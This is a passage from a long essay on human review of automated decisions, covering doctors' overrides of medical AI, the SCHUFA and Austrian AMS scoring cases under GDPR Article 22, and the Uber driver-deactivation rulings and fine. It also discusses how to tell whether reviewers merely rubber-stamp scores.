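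Counting all errors equally is unrealistic in medicine. Suppose that the 20 errors the doctor corrects are missed cancers and the 28.5 she adds are unnecessary follow-up scans. Most patients would accept that exchange. If correcting one of the AI's errors does w times as much good as one wrong override does harm, the condition becomes w·h·e > f·(1 − e), and oversight is worthwhile in this example when w is above about 1.4. But the weighting counts against the doctor if her wrong overrides mostly dismiss cancers that the AI correctly reported, because those mistakes do more harm than unnecessary scans.

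Doctors may disagree about what counts as an error. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses multiple myeloma, a cancer that doctors diagnose partly by checking whether plasma cells make up at least 10 percent of the bone marrow. Experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells to count, so an "error" may only mean that the AI disagreed with whoever labelled the data. Plasma cells are also rare, so a system can score well overall while missing many of them.

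Another reply is that doctors have information that the system lacks. The AI in the X-ray experiment was given only the image. If a patient has a persistent cough, a cloudy patch on the lung is more likely to be an infection, whereas the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. Giving radiologists the clinical history brought their estimates about 4 percent closer to the specialists' opinion. This is good evidence that doctors have something to contribute, but extra information justifies an override only if the doctor uses it well, and the same radiologists gained nothing on average from the AI's advice.

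Oversight has purposes besides accuracy. A doctor can explain a diagnosis and answer for it, and hospitals need people who can still read a scan when the system fails. Gitau worries that pathologists who leave routine work to an AI will gradually lose the ability to notice its mistakes. These may be good reasons to keep a doctor involved even below the break-even point, but more patients will then be misdiagnosed. A hospital that defends its doctors' reviews on these grounds should say how many extra errors it will accept.

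### The doctor in court

Medical negligence generally depends on fault, so a patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused an injury. A doctor who follows correct advice from the AI, or rejects wrong advice, will rarely have injured anyone. The difficult cases are those in which the doctor follows wrong advice or rejects correct advice.

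A doctor who follows an AI's wrong advice probably cannot defend herself just by blaming the AI, because checking it was her job. She can argue that competent colleagues would have made the same mistake. The heart-sound study would support that argument, since 42 of 48 physicians did not mention the AI's decline until someone asked. It would help her less if the patient's other symptoms had clearly contradicted the AI.

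Rejecting correct advice from an AI may be worse for a doctor, because the patient's lawyer can show the jury a warning that she dismissed. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on experiments that Michael Bernstein of Brown University led with mock juries. In one invented case a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in another a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the problem, 72.9 percent of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7 percent in the second. Both figures were lower when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors sided with the patient if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

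These were simulations, and courts have so far set few precedents. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a jury sees only the override that went wrong. Patients who avoided an unnecessary operation because the same doctor rejected a false alarm have no reason to sue. Jurors who know the AI's error rate can judge its warning more fairly, but they would also need to know how often the doctor's overrides had been right.

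Doctors who fear such a verdict can protect themselves by ordering another test whenever the AI flags something. Bernstein worries about this "defensive medicine", which costs money and frightens patients. It would also weaken oversight where oversight could do a lot of good. Schlicker and colleagues note that real systems tend to produce more false alarms than missed cases, so many of the overrides that patients need are rejections of a warning. The mock juries punished doctors for these rejections when they turned out to be mistaken. Bernstein's team found that double-checking the AI's results could lower a doctor's legal risk, if she has time.

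The hospital usually decides whether she has that time. Meaningful involvement also requires authority and information, and *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, from the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program, summarises a commentary that adds a practical ability to intervene. Of these, a doctor can supply only some of the information herself. Even so, people consistently hold doctors more liable than the hospitals that adopt AI or the companies that sell it, according to Johns Hopkins University research that Bettelheim cites.

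The American Medical Association is campaigning for laws that protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). A complete shield would go too far, because it would also cover a doctor who never looked at the scan. The association's own framework is more careful and divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). It also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that can pass a seller's legal costs on to its customers.

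The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue the AI's maker. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Bauer, it allows courts to presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. A patient may still go uncompensated if the AI was at least as accurate as its maker had promised and the doctor had a sensible reason to believe it. This is one form of the responsibility gap that philosophers discuss in connection with self-driving cars.

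## Credit scores in Germany and job-seeker scores in Austria

Someone who is refused a loan may not know who made the decision. One company calculated a credit score, another used it to refuse the loan, and each can say that the other is responsible. European data protection law gives the applicant stronger rights if software made the decision than if a person did. Courts have had to determine whether software or a person decided, first for German credit scores and then for an Austrian system that scored job-seekers.

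### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, including those based on profiling, which means using someone's data to assess or predict things such as their work performance, health or finances. The regulation's examples are rejecting an online loan application and recruiting online, both without any human intervention. The article is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but the EU Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected.

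The prohibition does not apply if an organisation needs a solely automated decision to make or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises the decision, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include safeguards, and the Court has held that these must provide at least the same three rights.

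This human intervention is a remedy for someone whom software has already refused. If an organisation's staff were meaningfully involved in the decision, it does not have to offer this remedy or give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved". A bank therefore has a reason to say that its staff make the decisions.

### Who refused the loan?

SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit bureau. It compares the data it holds on a person with past records of similar people, estimates how likely the person is to pay, and passes the result to banks and shops. Members of the German parliament have pointed out that credit scores can also determine whether someone gets to rent a flat. They did so in the question that led to the Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026), an official answer on credit bureaus.

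The case that reached the EU Court began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. According to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who thought that SCHUFA had said enough and declined to act. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the EU Court whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

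The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, that producing a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22. Its main argument was that applicants otherwise could not enforce their right to an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic because it would have taken no decision. The bank would have taken one, but could not explain the score because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates it. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a danger that companies would get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

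The EU Court therefore held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that an inadequate score led banks to refuse a loan in nearly all cases, and the EU Court considered this enough to meet the test. SCHUFA's scoring would then be unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covered it, and the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the only German provision that might provide an exception.

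The Court was deciding who should carry the duties that come with an automated decision, and it makes sense to place them on the company that knows how the score works. One objection is that treating the score as a decision confuses a decision with the advice behind it. If a surveyor values a house too low, the bank will probably refuse the mortgage, yet nobody would say that the surveyor refused it. But a surveyor can give reasons for a valuation, whereas the bureau withheld most of its reasons when the woman in this case asked for them.

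The ruling also changes the legal effect of a bank clerk's involvement. Software calculates every score, so once the score itself counts as the decision, the requirement that it be "solely" automated is met whatever the clerk does next. Her review matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank drew on the score. This is a better test than asking whether a person took part, because a clerk who confirms two hundred refusals in a morning has taken part but can hardly have considered each one. It is also harder to apply, because influence comes in degrees and the Court did not say whether a score that settles 80 percent of cases has enough influence to count as the decision.

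Human intervention works less well as a remedy if the bureau took the decision, because the bureau then has to provide it and nobody who works there can grant a loan. The electrician from the invented example at the start could get SCHUFA to delete its record of the debt he had already paid, but he would still need the bank to look at his application again.

### Three groups of job-seekers

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing a scoring system called AMAS in 2016. Advisers were to use it for every job-seeker from 1 January 2021. The system estimated the chance that a person would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used age group, gender, nationality group, education, health limitations, caring duties, occupation, previous career, the regional job market and how long the AMS had been handling the case.

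The score put each job-seeker into a group with high, medium or low prospects. Most support was to go to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news report on the end of the dispute. Someone with a low score could therefore miss out on an expensive training course. But the adviser was to make the final decision. She would discuss the score with the job-seeker, and if the job-seeker saw their prospects differently, she had to record that. She could also consider things the system left out, such as motivation, debts, addiction and housing.

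In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 unless the AMS could show a suitable legal basis by then. The authority objected that no statute specifically allowed this kind of profiling and that the system breached Article 22. It accepted that advisers made the final decision under the AMS's internal guidelines, but thought the guidelines were not binding and that outsiders could not check whether staff followed them. Because the AMS had shortened its consultations, advisers might routinely adopt the score.

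The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions taken without any human intervention, and that here the final decision lay with AMS staff, who were trained and bound by guidelines. It dismissed the worry that advisers would routinely accept the scores, because whether the AMS ensured that they used the system lawfully was separate from whether the system itself was lawful, and was not before the court. The court thus relied on the written rules and did not consider what advisers would do.

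### What the higher court wanted to know

The data protection authority appealed. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court waited for the EU Court's ruling on SCHUFA and issued its own judgment two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the judges sided with the AMS on the first objection. They held that the statutes described the service's task clearly enough and that a law does not have to name every use of data the task requires.

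Austria's Supreme Administrative Court disagreed with the lower court about Article 22. It held that the advisers' final say did not keep AMAS outside the article, because the banks in the SCHUFA case had the final say too. Separating the score from the decision could not change that, since the separation might be purely formal. Even if the guidelines and training showed that advisers would not rely *exclusively* on the score, the score could still be decisive in the end.

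The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back because the lower court had not established how advisers would use AMAS. The lower court had to find out which other factors counted and how much, and what procedure the AMS had set for using the score. If the score was decisive, the lower court would also have to look for a law authorising such decisions. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had already observed that the employment service's own statute plainly contained none, although another sufficiently clear legal rule might do. Nobody suggested that contract or consent could justify the system. So the AMS would probably win unless the score guided its advisers.

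The Austrian court applied the SCHUFA test in a setting that the EU Court had not designed it for. In SCHUFA, the gap in protection arose because one company held the explanation and another made the decision. The AMS did both, so a job-seeker would always have known whom to ask. But the danger of a token reviewer is at least as great when she works for the body that built the system, because her manager wants it used, whereas a bank can change its credit bureau. This counts against the argument that, within a single organisation, it is enough to ask the old question of whether the adviser's involvement is meaningful.

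### Full authority

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in the EU agency's database of rulings, the court confirmed that advisers kept full power to decide and could depart from the system's recommendation based on additional information. The system therefore did not make prohibited automated decisions. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, so the authority could only file an extraordinary one.

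The AMS won too late to save the project. The ban had covered storing the data as well as using it, so in autumn 2020 the service deleted almost everything it had developed, at a cost of about €2.5 million. AMS head Johannes Kopf said the service would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression, VOL.AT reports.

As Eurofound summarises it, the ruling relies heavily on the advisers' authority, which both sides had accepted since 2020. The higher court had asked about the score's influence. Advisers need authority for their involvement to be meaningful, but they may be free to ignore a score and still follow it every time, just as the physicians in the heart-sound study were free to keep their first answers but dropped correct ones to match the AI.

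The reference to additional information is more helpful. An adviser who learns that a job-seeker is about to lose her flat has a specific reason to depart from a score that does not reflect this. Even so, the court had to predict how thousands of conversations would go, because AMAS never became compulsory and there were no years of ordinary decisions to examine.

### How to tell whether a score decides

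Suppose advisers using a system like AMAS placed 95 of every 100 job-seekers in the group that the score indicated. The 5 percent override rate could mean that advisers were rubber-stamping the scores, or that they would have reached the same conclusions anyway from the same information about education, health and career. To tell the difference, we would need to know how often they would have chosen the same group without seeing the score.

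If they would have matched it in 94 cases out of 100, the score may have changed very little. If they would have matched it in only 70, then it changed the result for at least 25 people in every 100. Call the rate of agreement without the score *a* and the rate with it *b*. Among the people about whom advisers would have disagreed with the system, the share who ended up with the system's answer is at least

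(b − a) / (1 − a).

This is one in six in the first case and five in six in the second, although the override rate is 5 percent in both. The second set of advisers clearly draw strongly on the score, while the first may not.

An agency could measure *a* by hiding the score in a random sample of cases, or by having advisers write down their own assessment before they see the score. The second method is less reliable because an adviser who expects to see a score may put less effort into her own assessment. A few hundred cases would often be enough for a rough estimate.

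If the system sorts people by a cut-off, ordinary records can also help show how much the score influences advisers' decisions. Suppose the low group is for people with fewer than 25 points. People with 24 and 26 points are nearly alike, so an adviser who made up her own mind would treat most of them the same way. If 90 percent of those with 24 points end up in the low group, but only 10 percent of those with 26 do, advisers are following the score. This test shows the score's influence only near the cut-off, but an adviser's judgment ought to matter most there.

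An overall override rate can also fail to show whether staff depart from scores in people's favour or against them. A bank may refuse nearly everyone with a bad score and also turn down many people with good scores because they earn too little. Its staff then depart from the score often, but rarely to help the applicants whom the score harms. The finding in the SCHUFA case concerned only what happened to people whose scores were inadequate. For a job-seeker in the low group, the relevant figure would be how often advisers moved people up.

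A four-second review proves that nobody weighed anything, but a half-hour conversation does not prove that an adviser did. She could spend most of it on job advertisements and then accept the group shown on her screen. The data protection authority's point about shorter consultations was therefore a reasonable warning, but too weak to show by itself that AMAS was making the decisions.

Instructions are easy to obtain, and courts naturally turn to them. The useful ones are those that make it harder to override a score than to accept it. If an adviser has to justify every departure in writing but can accept the score with one click, the rule encourages her to accept it even though she has full authority to reject it. The same is true if her manager counts overrides, or if the training budget depends on how many people the system puts in the middle group. The AMS's duty to record a job-seeker's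 disagreement was a sensible safeguard, but it produced no record of the adviser's reasons.

The organisation that uses the score holds all of this evidence. The GDPR requires it to be able to show that it handles data lawfully, as the EU Court restated in the SCHUFA judgment. An organisation that says its staff decide should therefore have to produce the figures. This need not mean banning every new system until its figures exist, because they can only be collected once the system is in use. Austria might have learned more from a limited trial in which the regulator saw the results and no one could lose support because of a score. Similar evidence of what reviewers actually do matters in the enforcement against Uber over drivers blocked by software. The EU AI Act's oversight rules could make such evidence easier to collect, though complying with them would not show that a score had little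 influence.

### A right to an explanation, if someone used the score

The EU Court returned to credit scores in February 2025 in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the bureau had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement because she could not understand it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the bureau claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the bureau's interests against hers.

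This right helps someone find a mistake without understanding the whole model. The electrician might learn that he would have passed if the debt had not been listed as unpaid, and could then prove that he had paid it. A loan officer needs much the same information to review a score rather than just pass it on.

But the right to this kind of explanation still applies only if there was an automated decision, and Austria's highest administrative court takes that requirement literally. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof ruled on the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had requested in April 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by instalments or invoice. The lower court thought it sufficient that the score could influence such a decision. In its appeal, the bureau mocked this as asking whether it had contributed to one "somehow, somewhere,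 sometime perhaps". The judges agreed with the bureau and held that a court must identify a concrete decision about the man and establish that the score guided it.

Under the rule, bureaus don't have to explain every score they have issued, but an applicant must show how strongly the shop relied on his score before he can find out how the bureau calculated it. The shop knows how it uses scores and the bureau knows who requested them, while the applicant may know only that the website did not offer him payment by invoice.

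German courts have disagreed about whether SCHUFA-type scoring breaks the law. In LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court ordered a credit bureau to pay a woman €3,000 for non-material harm but dismissed the rest of her claim. Another regional court held that producing scores did not breach Article 22 and dismissed a man's entire claim, according to the appeal judgment, OLG Nürnberg (2025). The law professor Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, complained that most German civil courts were carrying on as before and defending their old position with new arguments. She pointed to France, where private bureaus may not collect data on consumers.

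Three weeks later, on 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases in which people wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to the appeal court in Dresden. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the court's reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. Where a lender or retailer actually based its decision on the score, SCHUFA must tell the customer how it rated each type of data and how much weight each rating carried relative to the others. The types of data include past defaults, recent credit applications, the amount of credit in use and the length of the customer's credit history. SCHUFA can't refuse merely by calling its method a trade secret.

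The Federal Court also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much of consumers, which partly supports Janal's complaint. But it did not presume that every score is decisive. The Dresden court must check each score individually, and the claimants must rewrite two parts of their requests that the judges found too vague. The judges also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Excluding it would be consistent with the EU Court's test, because lenders never see the base score and so do not draw on it. But this could leave people with no right to an explanation of the score SCHUFA shows them.

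A fair way to share the burden of proof would be to require the applicant to show only that the company refused them and had requested a score shortly before. Each of the four claimants already had a letter from SCHUFA listing the scores it had sent out over the past year, and the bureau could easily say who had received them. SCHUFA or the lender could then try to show that something else explained the refusal, since they can find out the reason and the applicant usually cannot.

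SCHUFA's scores will take some work to explain. In conference slides, Blasek (2025) counted more than 250 criteria behind its scores for six industries and concluded that the bureau had to make marked changes. She also expected legislation in this direction, although a German bill to regulate scoring had lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term.

### Rewriting Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data rules. It would have reworded Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. The larger change would have let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision. Under European regulators' guidelines, by contrast, an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if an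 effective and less intrusive method exists, and a human decision is often such a method.

A bank with a hundred loan officers could then have let software refuse applicants outright. Applicants would still have had the right to ask for human intervention afterwards, but many people never use such a right, and an officer who sees the case only after a refusal may be reluctant to reverse it. On the other hand, the bank would have had less reason to pretend that its staff were deciding, and it would have owed applicants an explanation that it can now avoid by adding a reviewer. Lawmakers could secure these benefits without making automated refusals easier if they required the same explanation whenever a score strongly influences a decision.

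The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, moved away from the proposal early. Its first compromise draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also describes the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present" in that draft.

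The governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the same day as the German rulings. The GDPR changes that White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* concern pseudonymised data, sensitive data and AI training, not Article 22. Together with the earlier draft, this makes it likely that the Council wants to keep the article as it is. However, a news report could easily omit a smaller amendment, so the claim that the Council has "saved" Article 22 can't be confirmed without the wording of the October text.

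The European Parliament seems to be heading the same way. A joint draft report by two of its committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Parliament is expected to agree its own position in February 2027, and the two can negotiate a final text only after that. Until that text becomes law, lenders and employment services must follow the current article as the EU Court interprets it.

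## Uber drivers blocked by software

The Austrian courts had to predict how advisers would use a scoring system that never came into regular service. Uber had been closing drivers' accounts for years before some of the drivers sued, so judges could examine an existing practice, but only Uber knew what its reviewers had done.

### Two reviewers in Krakow

Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber accused them of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. Uber replied that software had only flagged them. The software checked drivers against dozens of rules, and when it flagged someone, a risk team in Krakow investigated under internal protocols that required staff to look at other facts as well. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account.

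In March 2021 the district court accepted this description and found "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq. The court reasoned that the decisions were not automated because two employees made the final choice, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that result for three of the four drivers. Uber still relied on its two reviewers, but the court found that it had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had, or shown that their work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from the group that brought the cases, quotes both findings. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether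 to close the account.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview before closing the account. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court found that it made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. The court saw no sign that Uber had contacted the other three drivers or let them give their side.

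An interview is reasonable evidence, since a reviewer who talks to a driver can learn things that aren't in the software's data. But, as with the Austrian advisers' consultations, a conversation does not prove that the reviewer took what the driver said into account.

Requiring two reviewers to agree may also protect drivers less than it seems to. Suppose each reviewer would reject 40 percent of false fraud flags. If they judge independently, both will accept 36 percent of false flags (0.6 × 0.6). If the second reviewer adopts the first one's view, both will accept 60 percent, the same share as one reviewer alone.

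The three successful drivers also won the right to an explanation. Uber had argued that its anti-fraud methods were trade secrets, but the judges held that this could not justify withholding all explanation. The driver whom Uber had interviewed got no explanation, because the court limited the right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises that limit because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally takes. The criticism is persuasive, since a driver who has been interviewed still needs to know why the software flagged them.

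On the same day, the court ruled in two related cases in which other drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola had requested information. Biber (2024) notes in *Between Humans and Machines* that, across the three cases, the court treated several further processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides and calculating fares. The judges reasoned that successive fares determine what a driver can earn, though a single fare may matter little. The drivers won, but in October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound.

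### The fine of nearly €825 million

A different group of drivers prompted the Dutch regulator's investigation. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for informing drivers poorly and €290 million for sending their data outside the EU, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

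On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. According to the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the suspension became permanent. Blocked drivers could not earn anything through Uber.

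The authority found Uber in breach for taking solely automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits and for not telling drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped both practices.

Uber rejects the decision and has appealed. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as unnecessary detours, were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. The authority says that software did permanently deactivate some drivers with low ratings. Uber's internal records ought to be able to settle this disagreement.

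Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That would come to about €6.5 million per driver, but the count excludes other years and drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85 percent of that turnover, and the maximum is 4 percent, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

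Despite its size, the fine gives other companies limited guidance on how good a human review must be. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so the Dutch authority did not have to decide that question. The 2023 judgment is more useful on this point because Uber had reviewers and still lost. The fine may also be overturned. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

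### Who has to prove that the review was real

A driver who loses her account knows what the message said and when it arrived, but only the company knows who opened her file, what they saw, how long they spent on it and how often they reject the software's flags. If she has to prove that the human review was a formality, she will usually lose, even if the review was careless.

After the Amsterdam district court's 2021 rulings, drivers' groups complained that workers had to show they had been subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency, as Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported. Dutch civil procedure normally requires whoever asserts a fact to prove it, but it allows exceptions, and the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. In *Webinar Basiscursus AVG & UAVG*, lecture slides for a data protection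 course, Zwenne (2023) asks whether the Court of Appeal's Uber ruling partly reversed the burden of proof.

Zwenne compares it with the Amsterdam district court's judgment against Facebook three weeks earlier. The court held that Facebook Ireland had to prove it had informed its users properly, partly because the relevant facts lay mainly in its own domain. But the foundation that sued still had to support its claims. It also tried to hold Facebook's American parent and Dutch subsidiary responsible, and failed because it had not said specifically enough which data processing it meant.

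The same division would suit drivers. A driver should have to identify the decision and give some reason to think it came from software, such as a message that accuses her of fraud without details. The company should then have to show what its reviewers did. Uber could have offered the Court of Appeal the reviewers' training records, a few anonymised files and a count of the flags they had rejected, without revealing how its software detects fraud.

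The drawback is that an honest company with poor records may lose a case it deserved to win. But the company can start keeping better records immediately, whereas a driver cannot obtain evidence that only the company has.

### One dismissal under five tests

Suppose a company's software flags a driver for deliberate detours on fourteen airport trips in one month. Two reviewers in another country look at her file for three minutes and see the flag and a map of the trips. Either of them could reject the flag, but both confirm it without contacting her, so she can't tell them that the usual bridge was shut for repairs. The next morning, the company messages her to say it has permanently closed her account for fraud.

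Under the Amsterdam ruling she would probably win. The company can name two reviewers, but so could Uber, and nobody heard her side. A ten-minute call beforehand would have made the company's case much stronger, and would probably have saved her job if the caller had asked about the route and checked her answer.

In March 2025 the Dutch authority tried to describe real review more directly, opening a consultation on draft guidance about human intervention. PPC Land reports that the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when warranted. Our two reviewers had that authority, and overruling the software was warranted, but they didn't know that because they hadn't asked for an explanation. The draft would therefore help this driver only if failing to look for an explanation counts as failing to use one's authority. Careful reviewers also make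 mistakes, so one mistake can't show that a review is a sham. The reviewers' record over several hundred flags would be better evidence.

In 2023 Worker Info Exchange warned that a UK bill would remove the protection that the drivers had just won in Amsterdam. That bill lapsed, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change by adding Articles 22A to 22D to the UK's version of the GDPR, which have applied since February 2026. The test is still whether there was meaningful human involvement, but anyone applying it must now consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. That favours our driver, because the software was assessing her honesty and the reviewers added nothing to its assessment.

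But UK law no longer generally prohibits solely automated dismissals. The strict limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. In other cases the company must tell the driver about the decision, let her comment on it, provide human intervention if she asks and allow her to contest it. She would get a proper hearing only after losing her income, and only if she knew to ask. In a Dutch survey that PPC Land cites, almost 40 percent of people did not know they could ask for human intervention.

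A British company must offer these safeguards if it admits that its software makes the decisions, but not if it persuades a court that its reviewers were meaningfully involved. It therefore has the same reason as a German bank to exaggerate what its staff do. The government can also make regulations specifying which kinds of review count as meaningful. This could bring welcome certainty if the regulations describe what reviewers must find out. But if they required only two signatures, the review that failed our driver would count as meaningful.

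Under California's SB 947, which deals specifically with discipline and dismissal, an employer should not dismiss someone based on a system's output alone. A person has to look for other evidence. Our reviewers would fail this test because the map they checked showed the same trips that had triggered the flag. Treating the map as confirmation repeats the mistake of the radiologist who counts one shadow on an X-ray twice. Passenger complaints, the driver's own account or a list of road closures would be new evidence.

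A rule that Colorado adopted in November 2026 avoids the problem of proof by presuming that a score influenced a decision once a reviewer has seen it. Our driver would not need to know how long the reviewers spent on her file, because the company's system would show that they had seen the flag. The company could try to rebut the presumption by having other reviewers judge a sample of files with the flags hidden and comparing the results.

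The presumption treats good and bad reviewers alike, because even someone who spends a week investigating a flag has seen it. That would be unfair if influence alone made a dismissal unlawful, but the presumption is a reasonable basis for giving the driver an explanation and a chance to appeal. Before a dismissal takes effect, she needs something closer to the Californian approach, because a reviewer who had to find evidence besides the trip data would have had a good reason to call her.

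### Officials who rely on a system

The Court of Appeal noted that a fraud allegation could also affect a driver's taxi licence. If the company reported our driver to the licensing authority and an official revoked her licence because of the report, she could use an argument from UK administrative law that does not depend on whether the decision was automated.

The argument comes from a 1976 dispute about schools. A newly elected majority on Tameside council wanted to drop a plan to abolish selection in its schools, and the education secretary ordered the council to go ahead with it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against him because he had no adequate grounds for concluding that the council was acting unreasonably. Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". Lawyers call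 this the Tameside duty.

Under this duty, an official should find out enough about a software system before relying on it. The licensing official should ask what counts as a detour, how often the flags are wrong and whether anyone has spoken to the driver, but he would not need to understand the code. If he asked nothing, his decision could be unlawful even if he thought about it for an hour, because he would not know how reliable the report was.

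A 2020 case about facial recognition shows that British judges can take this line of reasoning seriously, although the case concerned a different duty. South Wales Police used software to pick out wanted people in crowds. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose the data it had used to train the system. The force pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the judges did not think this was enough, noting that people also make mistakes in identification.

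The Tameside duty also helps with evidence, because public bodies must be candid with the court when someone challenges their decisions. But the duty doesn't bind a private company like Uber, and judges usually let officials decide how much to inquire unless their choice is irrational. An official who asked the company for its error rate and accepted a plausible answer would probably satisfy the duty.

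### Cost, delay and paperwork

Employers object that real review is expensive. If a company reviews 10,000 fraud flags a month, spending 20 minutes on each at €30 an hour, the reviews cost €100,000 a month. If a tenth of the flags are false and reviewers catch half of those, they save 500 honest drivers from losing their accounts, at a cost of €200 per driver. Few people would think that too much to protect someone's livelihood. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one flag in a thousand were false, the cost would be €20,000 for each driver saved, and the company might do better to spend the money on a good appeals process.

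A rule costs businesses more to follow when it covers more kinds of decisions. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work in 2025, he complained that it would burden businesses that used even innocuous tools. This is a fair reason not to require an investigation every time software changes a shift, but it is a weak objection to a rule for dismissals, which are rarer and do much more harm.

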